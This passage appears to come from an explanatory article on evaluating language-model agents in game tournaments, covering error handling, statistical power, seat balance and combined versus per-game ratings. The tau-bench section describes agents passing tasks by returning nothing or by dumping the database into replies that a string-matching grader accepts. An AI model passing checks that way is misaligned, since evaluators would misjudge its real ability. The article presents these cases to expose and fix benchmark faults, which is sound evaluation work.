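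| | Original description | Formal description | Minimal description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |

The plainer descriptions left one model's behaviour unchanged and made the other bluff about eight times as often. The reason for the increase is unclear. Only the original description uses the word "bluff", and the plainer versions remind the player of the range of legal claims in each round.

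Pechon-Elkins and Chun could correct all this because they had kept the models' raw replies. If they had stored only the parsed moves, Kimi K2 would have appeared to defect round after round, with no sign that it hadn't answered.

### An agent that does nothing

Empty replies can also earn points in a benchmark without opponents. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks in tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark. In the tasks it passes, the customer asks for something that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes.

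The silent agent's 38% on the airline tasks would have ranked it above an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The silent agent would also have looked perfectly reliable, because it passes the same tasks every time and its pass^k stays at 38% however many attempts an evaluator requires. An agent that printed the whole database could pass another 2% of the airline tasks, where the grader only searches the reply for certain text.

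Sierra, the company behind tau-bench, released revised versions in June 2025 and March 2026. For the June version, it audited the simulated users and fixed problems such as conversations that ended too soon. For the March version, it used outside audits to help repair many of the airline, shop and telephone-support tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from a university leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks and directs readers to a version without them.

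Correcting an answer key or a simulated user doesn't by itself stop a silent agent from passing. When the right action is to change nothing, the grader also has to check what the agent told the customer. An evaluator can test a particular version of a benchmark for this fault by running a silent agent on it, and publishing that agent's score would give readers a baseline for the other agents' scores.

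### How much one game shows

Even when every reply is legal, a single game is weak evidence of which agent is better. An agent that is 50 Elo points stronger than its opponent wins 57% of their games, so picking the winner of one game as the better agent is barely more reliable than guessing. For two evenly matched agents, the 95% margin of error on a win rate after $n$ games is about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$, or 31 percentage points after 10 games, 22 after 20 and 10 after 100.

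Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate that it takes 356 games between two agents to detect a 50-point gap. They used a deliberately cautious bound, but the usual approximation gives a similar number, about 380 games for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Their own tournament had only 10 to 18 games of each type per pairing, so they don't use head-to-head results to say which of two models is better.

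An organiser can learn more from each game by cancelling out some of the luck. Game Arena's poker tournament did this with its mirrored deals. Suppose an agent wins 100 chips with a pair of aces, and its opponent wins 90 with the same aces when the hand is dealt the other way round. Over the two hands, the agent gets credit for 10 chips instead of 100. If each result has variance $\sigma^2$ and the two results have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

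$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,(1+\rho)$$

Cards that help an agent in one hand help its opponent in the other, so $\rho$ is usually negative. If the cards account for 80% of the variance, $\rho$ is −0.8, and the two mirrored hands are as informative as ten unrelated ones. Mirroring doesn't remove the randomness in the agents' choices, and it works properly only if the agents don't remember the first deal.

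Swapping seats removes an advantage that playing more games would not remove. Suppose the player who moves first wins 60% of games between equals. An agent that moves first in 70% of its games will then win 54% of them against an equal opponent. Roles matter even more in Secret Mafia. When RLGaming tested successive versions of an agent for the unrestricted division, they won 88% to 96% of their games as mafia, while their win rate on the village side rose from 16% to 60%. An agent that wins 90% of games as mafia and 50% otherwise would score 63% if it were mafia in a third of its games, its fair share, and 70% if it were mafia in half of them.

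The *MINDGAMES* organisers have since published a fixed tournament that balances seats and roles. A new agent plays 198 games against leading agents from the competition, chosen partly for their low error rates. This should remove most of the wins that come only from an opponent's error, although the Codenames opponents made errors in 6% to 25% of their games during the competition.

### Why small tournaments can't separate the leaders

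In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played a strategy game in which each side sees only the area around its own units and tries to destroy the other's base. They played 54 matches in total, so about half of the 105 possible pairs never played each other.

GPT-5.5 came first with seven wins in seven matches, but the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 59% to 100%. Gemini Flash 3.5 came second with an average of 2.40 points per match, where a win is worth 3 points and a draw 1. Its interval, from 1.50 to 3.00, overlaps most of the interval for eighth-placed GLM 5.2, from 0.50 to 2.67. Ricci also fitted ratings that adjust for the strength of each model's opponents, and the order was almost the same. He gives this agreement little weight because both rankings come from the same few results, and he calls the leaderboard a preliminary description.

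Ricci also concluded that moving first gave no advantage, because the first player won 24 of 53 decided matches. With so few matches, the margin of error is 13 percentage points, so the data can't exclude a substantial advantage for either side.

He recommends at least 20 matches per pairing, with the sides swapped. For 15 models, that would take 2,100 matches and cost about $3,600 at the average prices he reports. The result of each pairing would still be uncertain by about 22 percentage points, but each model's overall win rate, based on 280 matches, would be uncertain by only about 6 points.

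### Measuring progress during play

Long games with many players yield even less information for the effort. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had language models play eight-player games of Civilization V, a strategy game that lasts hundreds of turns, and each game took about a day. An average player wins one game in eight, so after 30 games the margin of error on its win rate is 12 percentage points, about as large as the win rate.

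The researchers therefore also scored the games turn by turn. They trained a statistical model to estimate each player's chance of winning from information such as its cities, technology and army. They then averaged these estimates over the game, giving later turns more weight, and compared each player with the strongest one. A player that almost wins gets more credit than one that collapses early, although both lose. The resulting ratings settled after 20 to 30 games for some agents and 50 to 60 for others.

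This replaces some of the luck in the final result with the risk that the estimates are wrong. Chen and colleagues found that the game's own score predicted military victories well but scientific, cultural and diplomatic ones badly. Their chosen model did better, and its predictions improved as the games went on. Six other ways of estimating the chances ranked the agents in nearly the same order (an average correlation of 0.925). All seven learned from the same games, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

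In 146 of 551 games, the eventual winner was not the strongest player by this measure. The researchers adjusted those games' standings to put the winner first, which hardly changed the overall ranking. Without the adjustment, an agent that specialized in late surprises would get too little credit.

*CivBench* also includes the kind of baseline that would have exposed the fault in tau-bench. A player that chose technologies and policies at random was rated 1,339, and the game's built-in program was rated 1,500. All the language models beat the random player, but none reliably beat the built-in program.

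### Errors in a column of their own

Following the rules is part of competence. A purchasing agent that sends unreadable orders is bad at its job, however well it bargains, and its owner needs to know that. This justifies counting an agent's own errors against it, but not rewarding it for its opponents' errors or treating a developer's token limit as a choice to defect. In a combined score, the effect of a mistake also depends on the game's error rule. An illegal clue in Codenames loses the whole game, while an unreadable reply in the *MINDGAMES* prisoner's dilemma loses a few points at most and sometimes none.

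A separate column for errors avoids this. The *MINDGAMES* organisers recommend that leaderboards distinguish clean games from those with errors, and report how often each agent and its opponents forfeited. Ricci's leaderboard already shows the share of each model's actions that were illegal. The model with the lowest share did not have the best results, so readers need to see both. Gemini Pro 3.1 had the lowest share, 1.1%, but won only two of its five matches. GPT-5.5 won every match with a share of 5.6%, the same as the share across all the tournament's actions.

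The line between errors and strategy isn't always clear, however. Ricci traced about 58% of the 295 illegal actions to models losing track of the game, for example by giving orders to a unit that no longer existed or attacking a place they couldn't see. Keeping track of a partly hidden situation is one of the skills the game is supposed to test. In the final stage of *MINDGAMES*, about 90% of the failures in Colonel Blotto were formatting errors, but all of those in Codenames were illegal clues. Much of the challenge in Codenames is finding a clue that is both useful and legal. An error column is therefore more useful if it separates replies the parser couldn't read from readable moves that broke a rule.

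Win rates in clean games can mislead too. An agent that tends to make illegal moves when it is losing will look better if the organiser drops those games, because that removes many of its defeats. The organiser can guard against this by publishing the win rates for both all games and clean games.

Separate columns also help developers decide what to fix. A higher token limit may be enough to prevent empty replies, but illegal moves can be harder to eliminate. STARS had its agent write code to filter out forbidden Codenames clues, but the agent still made errors in a quarter of its games.

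## Whether strategic skill is one ability or several

Even if errors are reported in a separate column, an evaluator has to decide whether to combine results from different games. The best argument for combining them assumes that one underlying ability explains most of the differences between agents, and that each game measures this ability imperfectly. If so, an agent may suit one game and be unlucky in another, but these deviations tend to cancel out over many games, so the average is a better estimate of the ability than any single result.

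People choosing an AI system need a ranking because they will usually deploy only one. If an evaluator publishes scores for ten games and no total, readers have to weigh the scores themselves, and many will look only at the game they know best. A total is more useful if the games rank agents in a similar order, which researchers can check.

### Fifty generated games

The most thorough check is GENSTRAT, whose solved games provided the earlier comparison with equilibrium play. Its generator creates two-player, zero-sum betting games by choosing the deck, hand size, betting order and extra rounds such as auctions, then writes a rulebook for each game. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, can sometimes peek at an opponent's card with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and loses three points at the end for each king. A model can apply what it knows about poker to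 these games, but it can't have memorized their solutions.

The generator kept 2,000 of the 12,351 games it tried, rejecting those that ran too long, favoured one seat or had rules that almost never applied. From these, Shadarevian and colleagues selected 50 that were far apart on preliminary measures of complexity. They then measured each game on five axes:

- State space is the number of different situations a player can face, on a logarithmic scale.
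- Temporal contingency is how much the comparison between actions depends on the unseen cards and the rest of the deal.
- Opponent dependence is how much that comparison changes from one opponent to another.
- Private information is how much a player gains by taking its own cards into account when it plans.
- Precision is how much a player loses by choosing a neighbour of the best action, such as a slightly larger bet.

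The axes come from simulated play between simple programs, so the language models' results did not affect them. The name "temporal contingency" is slightly misleading because a game with a single move can get the maximum. For example, suppose a player bets on a hidden coin, winning 1 for a right guess and losing 1 for a wrong one. Neither guess is better on average, and the better guess depends entirely on the coin.

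Twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. Not every pair met, because the three models added last, including GPT-6 Astra, each faced only three to five of the others. Pairs that did meet played each deal twice with the seats swapped. The researchers gave each model a strength $\alpha$, fitted so that the difference between two strengths predicts the chip margin:

$$y = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \text{error}$$

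Here $y$ is the number of chips that model $i$ gains minus the number that model $j$ gains. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72, followed by GPT-5.4 (+0.64), then Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both +0.63). Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56, about two chips behind the next-weakest model. The order of the top four is uncertain, since Astra's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 0.94.

### How well the ranking carries over

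A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table compares the 50-game ranking with several others.

| Compared with the ranking on all 50 games | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Random sets of 5 of the 50 games (median) | 0.89 |
| Random sets of 12 of the 50 games (median) | 0.94 |
| Ten fresh betting games | 0.96 |
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
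| Six games of other kinds, one at a time | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| The same six games, pooled | 0.95 |
| LMArena's ranking of chatbots | 0.75 |

At 0.94, a typical model is about one place away from its position in the full ranking. One in twenty random sets of 12 games scored below 0.78, and at 0.78 a typical model is more than two places away. These figures somewhat overstate how closely 12 games reproduce the full ranking, because the 12 are also part of the 50. The fresh games are a better test because the researchers fixed their predictions before any model had played them.

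The six games of other kinds were three card games, a board game with hidden pieces, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. The 50-game ranking correlated with the pooled results at 0.95, compared with 0.72 for LMArena's ranking, which is based on people's votes. When Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for the LMArena ranking, the 50-game ranking's correlation was still 0.90. With only ten models, the confidence interval for that figure is wide (0.34 to 1.00), but the 50-game ranking does seem to measure something beyond general capability.

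The 50-game order is less useful for choosing among the best models. Among the five frontier models that played the six games, the correlation between that order and the order in each game averages only about 0.4. The correlation is negative for the board game, where Claude Fable 5.1 came first. The same model came eighth of ten in Hidden Agenda, a card game with secret objectives. Five models are too few for precise figures, but much of the agreement in the table clearly comes from the gap between strong and weak models.

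As in Game Arena's poker tournament, the ranking also depends on what the evaluator counts. Ranking the models by how often they won, instead of by chips, produced an order from the same matches that correlated at only 0.77 with the published one. In the negotiation, the 50-game ranking correlated at 0.82 with how much each model earned for itself, but only at 0.54 with how much value the two sides created together.

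### What varies from game to game

The case against a single number starts with how much each model's strength varies from game to game. Shadarevian and colleagues compared each model's departures from its own average in individual games with the differences between the models' averages. After they removed the estimated noise, the variance of the departures was 0.34 times the variance of the averages. The standard deviation was about 0.51 chips for the departures and 0.87 chips for the averages.

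Llama's very low average inflates the 0.87. Without Llama, the two standard deviations are about 0.44 and 0.36, and the ratio of the variances rises to 0.65, with a wide confidence interval of 0.14 to 1.31. Among the other eleven models, how well a model suits a particular game therefore matters almost as much as how good it is overall.

This is compatible with the high correlations, because departures cancel out in an average. If $r$ is the ratio of the variances and we ignore noise, an average over $n$ games has a correlation of

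$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r/n}}$$

with the average over an unlimited number of similar games. At $r = 0.65$, this is 0.78 for one game and 0.97 for twelve. The average is reliable for someone who cares about many such games, but much less so for someone who cares about one. Suppose a model leads another by 0.1 chips on average. If the departures follow a bell curve, it will be the stronger of the two in only about 58% of individual games.

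Some of this variation changes the gaps between models but not their order. If one model beats another by 2 chips in an easy game and by 6 in a hard one, both models' scores depart from their averages, but the same model wins both times. This is common in GENSTRAT. The gap between the best and worst models is 1.8 chips in the third of games with the least temporal contingency and 5.0 in the third with the most. Higher stakes account for part of the increase.

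To find patterns that the models share, the researchers also rescaled each model's 50 results so that every model had the same average and spread, then searched for the pattern that explained the most variation. The strongest pattern explained 38%, more than the 33% that noise alone could easily produce. The 38% doesn't measure how much of strategic ability is general, because the rescaling removed the differences between the models' averages. The pattern is mostly the stretching, since strong models gain and weak models lose in games that score high on it. The remaining 62% is noise and individual quirks. A second pattern explained 16%, which chance could produce, although 50 games may be too few to detect a weak pattern.

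These games provide little evidence for two or three separate strategic abilities. The models' performance is better described by one general level of skill, which matters more in complex games, plus peculiarities of each model that are hard to predict. The five axes help only a little in predicting them. Of the 60 relationships between a model and an axis, 11 were statistically significant, six of them for temporal contingency. Astra, for example, was average in the simplest third of the games but came first in the other two thirds. The axes explained about a third of the variation between games for Astra and GPT-5.4, and almost none for Claude Fable 5.1 or DeepSeek V3.1.

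### A direct test in social games

Games that have more players and allow conversation might reveal abilities that two-player card games do not. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) tested this with eight models in 928 games for two to five players. The five types of game involved forming coalitions, agreeing on a schedule, sharing a limited resource, surviving a shoot-out and choosing the highest number that nobody else chose. In each round, the models exchanged messages, privately predicted what the others would do, and acted.

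The researchers compared three ways of predicting which of two models would score higher. They scored each method by how often it gave a higher prediction to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rating per model | 0.67 |
| One rating, adjusted for each type of game | 0.69 |
| Up to seven abilities per model, weighted differently in each type of game | 0.67 to 0.70 |

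Adding abilities barely improved the predictions, which supports a single rating, but none of the methods predicted very well. On average, the ranking for each type of game put about 84% of pairs in the same order as the overall ranking. GPT-5 led in four types but came fourth at scheduling, where the players had to agree on one option even though each preferred a different one.

Shoresh and colleagues also point out that the lowest-ranked model outscored the highest-ranked about a quarter of the time. This is consistent with the rating, since the 183-point gap between them predicts 26%, but it shows how small the differences between the models were. The differences were even smaller when the models couldn't send messages, so a ranking from games without messages could miss much of what separates models that can talk to each other.

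Measures of behaviour during play predicted the results better, with an accuracy of 0.75, or 0.82 when each type of game had its own weights. The most useful measures were how much a model's messages influenced the other players and how predictable its own actions were. A developer can learn from these measures, but a buyer can't use them as a forecast, because they come from the same games whose results they predict.

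### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Game Arena's first three games disagree far more. Eight models played all three, and the table ranks them among themselves. (Eleven models played chess and ten played poker. GPT-5.2 came fourth in the full chess ranking, behind o3, which did not play Werewolf.)

| | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2 | 5 | 2 |
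| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

Models' rankings correlate at 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.02 between chess and poker. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led chess with a rating of 1,325, almost 400 points above GPT-5.2, but lost about 15 big blinds per 100 hands at poker, where GPT-5.2 won 47. Each model played about 180,000 hands, so luck can't explain a difference this large. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute much of Gemini's loss to caution. Gemini voluntarily put money into the pot in only 55% of hands, the lowest share of any model.

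These games probably differ more than GENSTRAT's, which are all short two-player games with new rules. Chess has no hidden cards, and Werewolf has eight players who talk. Chess and poker are also famous, so a model's results may depend on how much it learned about each in training. The software differs too. Models in GENSTRAT choose from a menu of legal actions, while Game Arena's chess players have to work out which moves are legal and lose after four failed attempts at a move. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game. As in *MINDGAMES*, how the software handles errors can explain part of the difference in a model's results between games.

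When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues started chess games from 20 popular openings, the ranking of the eleven models stayed the same except that the two Gemini models swapped places. Rankings thus seem to carry over well between similar games but poorly between very different ones.

The choice of models may explain some of the contrast, however. The GENSTRAT tournament included much weaker models, which lose at almost everything and so raise the correlations. The order of its five frontier models also differed from the overall order in several of the six additional games. Each correlation in Game Arena is uncertain by several tenths because it is based on only eight models. It is safest to conclude only that poker and chess can rank good models very differently, since the rankings may still be related.

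### One rating for ten games

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that models' strength was "not consistent across games" and wanted summaries that separate different skills instead of "a single opaque score". But they also planned a combined rating, because separate measures for each game make it hard to see how a model does overall.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) now provides that rating. It combines 147,015 matches among 39 models in ten games. Each match is reduced to a win, draw or loss, each game gets the same total weight, and each model receives one Elo-style rating. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361) and Claude Fable 5.2 (356). Six other ways of combining the results kept about 96% to 97% of model pairs in the same order, so the ranking depends little on which one is used. However, all the methods used the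 same ten games, so their agreement doesn't show whether other games would produce a similar ranking.

The choice of games matters more. Five of the ten games are board games without hidden information, such as chess and checkers, so they make up half of the total weight. A company that wants an agent to negotiate gets a ranking in which bargaining makes up a tenth of the weight.

Two models with nearly equal ratings can also have opposite strengths. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243, which predicts an almost even match. Opus 5 won 54 of their 68 games at board games other than chess, while Sol won 118 of their 200 poker matches. Their relative strength also varies among board games. In the current ratings for individual games, Sol leads by 442 points in chess and Opus 5 leads by 284 in checkers.

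A combined rating can predict the wrong win rates even when every game ranks the models in the same order. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) notes that when performance differs by category, there may be no single score that matches the weighted win probabilities. For example, suppose A is 400 points better than B at chess, B is 400 better than C, and all three are equal at poker. If they play both games equally often, the overall win rates are:

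| | Chess | Poker | Both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 91% | 50% | 70% |
| B against C | 91% | 50% | 70% |
| A against C | 99% | 50% | 75% |

A single rating that matched the first two overall rates would predict that A beats C 85% of the time. One rating per game would be exactly right, but no single rating fits the mixture. In the real data, the combined rating can be misleading about an individual game. Gemini 4 Carbon's combined lead over last-placed GPT-6 Luna implies an 88% win rate, while its lead in chess implies 99.9%.

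Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their rating assumes "one transitive latent strength", and they also publish a leaderboard for each game. This largely resolves the tension in the earlier paper, because a combined score is much less opaque when readers can look up results for the games that matter to them.

### Ways to report the results

An evaluator can publish one average score, a profile of scores, the results for every pairing, or an average with the worst case. These options have different drawbacks and suit different decisions.

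| Report | Main cost | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| One average | Hides differences between games and depends on their weights | Making a shortlist, or choosing a model for many varied tasks |
| Profile by game type or role | Has less data behind each number, and someone must define the types | Choosing a model for a known kind of work, or deciding what to improve |
| Every pairing | Needs many matches and is hard to read | Predicting a particular match, or checking for cycles |
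| Average with a worst case | Needs a search for weaknesses, and the lowest result is often partly bad luck | Choosing a model when one bad failure would be expensive |

Profiles are most convincing when their categories come from the game. In Werewolf, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did poorly as the seer, who has to share secret information without attracting suspicion, so someone assembling a team could give them another role. But replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved the team, whatever the role, so a profile would not affect the decision to include it.

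Profiles of broader skills require more judgement. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers to rate how much each game demands six skills, such as planning or social reasoning, though some games had only three raters. A model's social score is an average of its game results, weighted towards the games rated as more social, and not a separate test of social reasoning. The published profiles scale each skill from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best, so they compare models but don't show whether any of them is good enough for a job.

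With 39 models there are 741 pairs per game, and playing all the planned matches in all ten games would have cost about $3.8 million. Plomecka and colleagues spent $1.4 million by stopping a pairing early when the ratings already made the stronger model clear. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played 96% of their planned matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%. In a test on a complete chess tournament, this method produced almost the same ranking with a quarter of the games. But because it relies on the ratings to decide which pairings need more data, it may miss cases where a weak model's style happens to beat a strong one.

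Results from GENSTRAT's six additional games show what reporting a worst case can add. The figures are in units of each game's typical variation under random play, and zero is the average of the ten models.

| | Average of six games | Worst game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.31 | −0.41 |

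Astra is the best choice whether we rank models by their average or by their worst game. The next three models are almost tied on average, and their order reverses if we rank them by their worst game. A buyer who can't predict which kind of game will come up might therefore prefer GPT-5.4 to Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the differences are small enough that they could be luck, and a model's worst result tends to drop as an evaluator adds games, even if the model stays the same. The worst result also covers only the opponents in the tournament, and finding the worst opponent takes a separate search, as KataGo's record shows.
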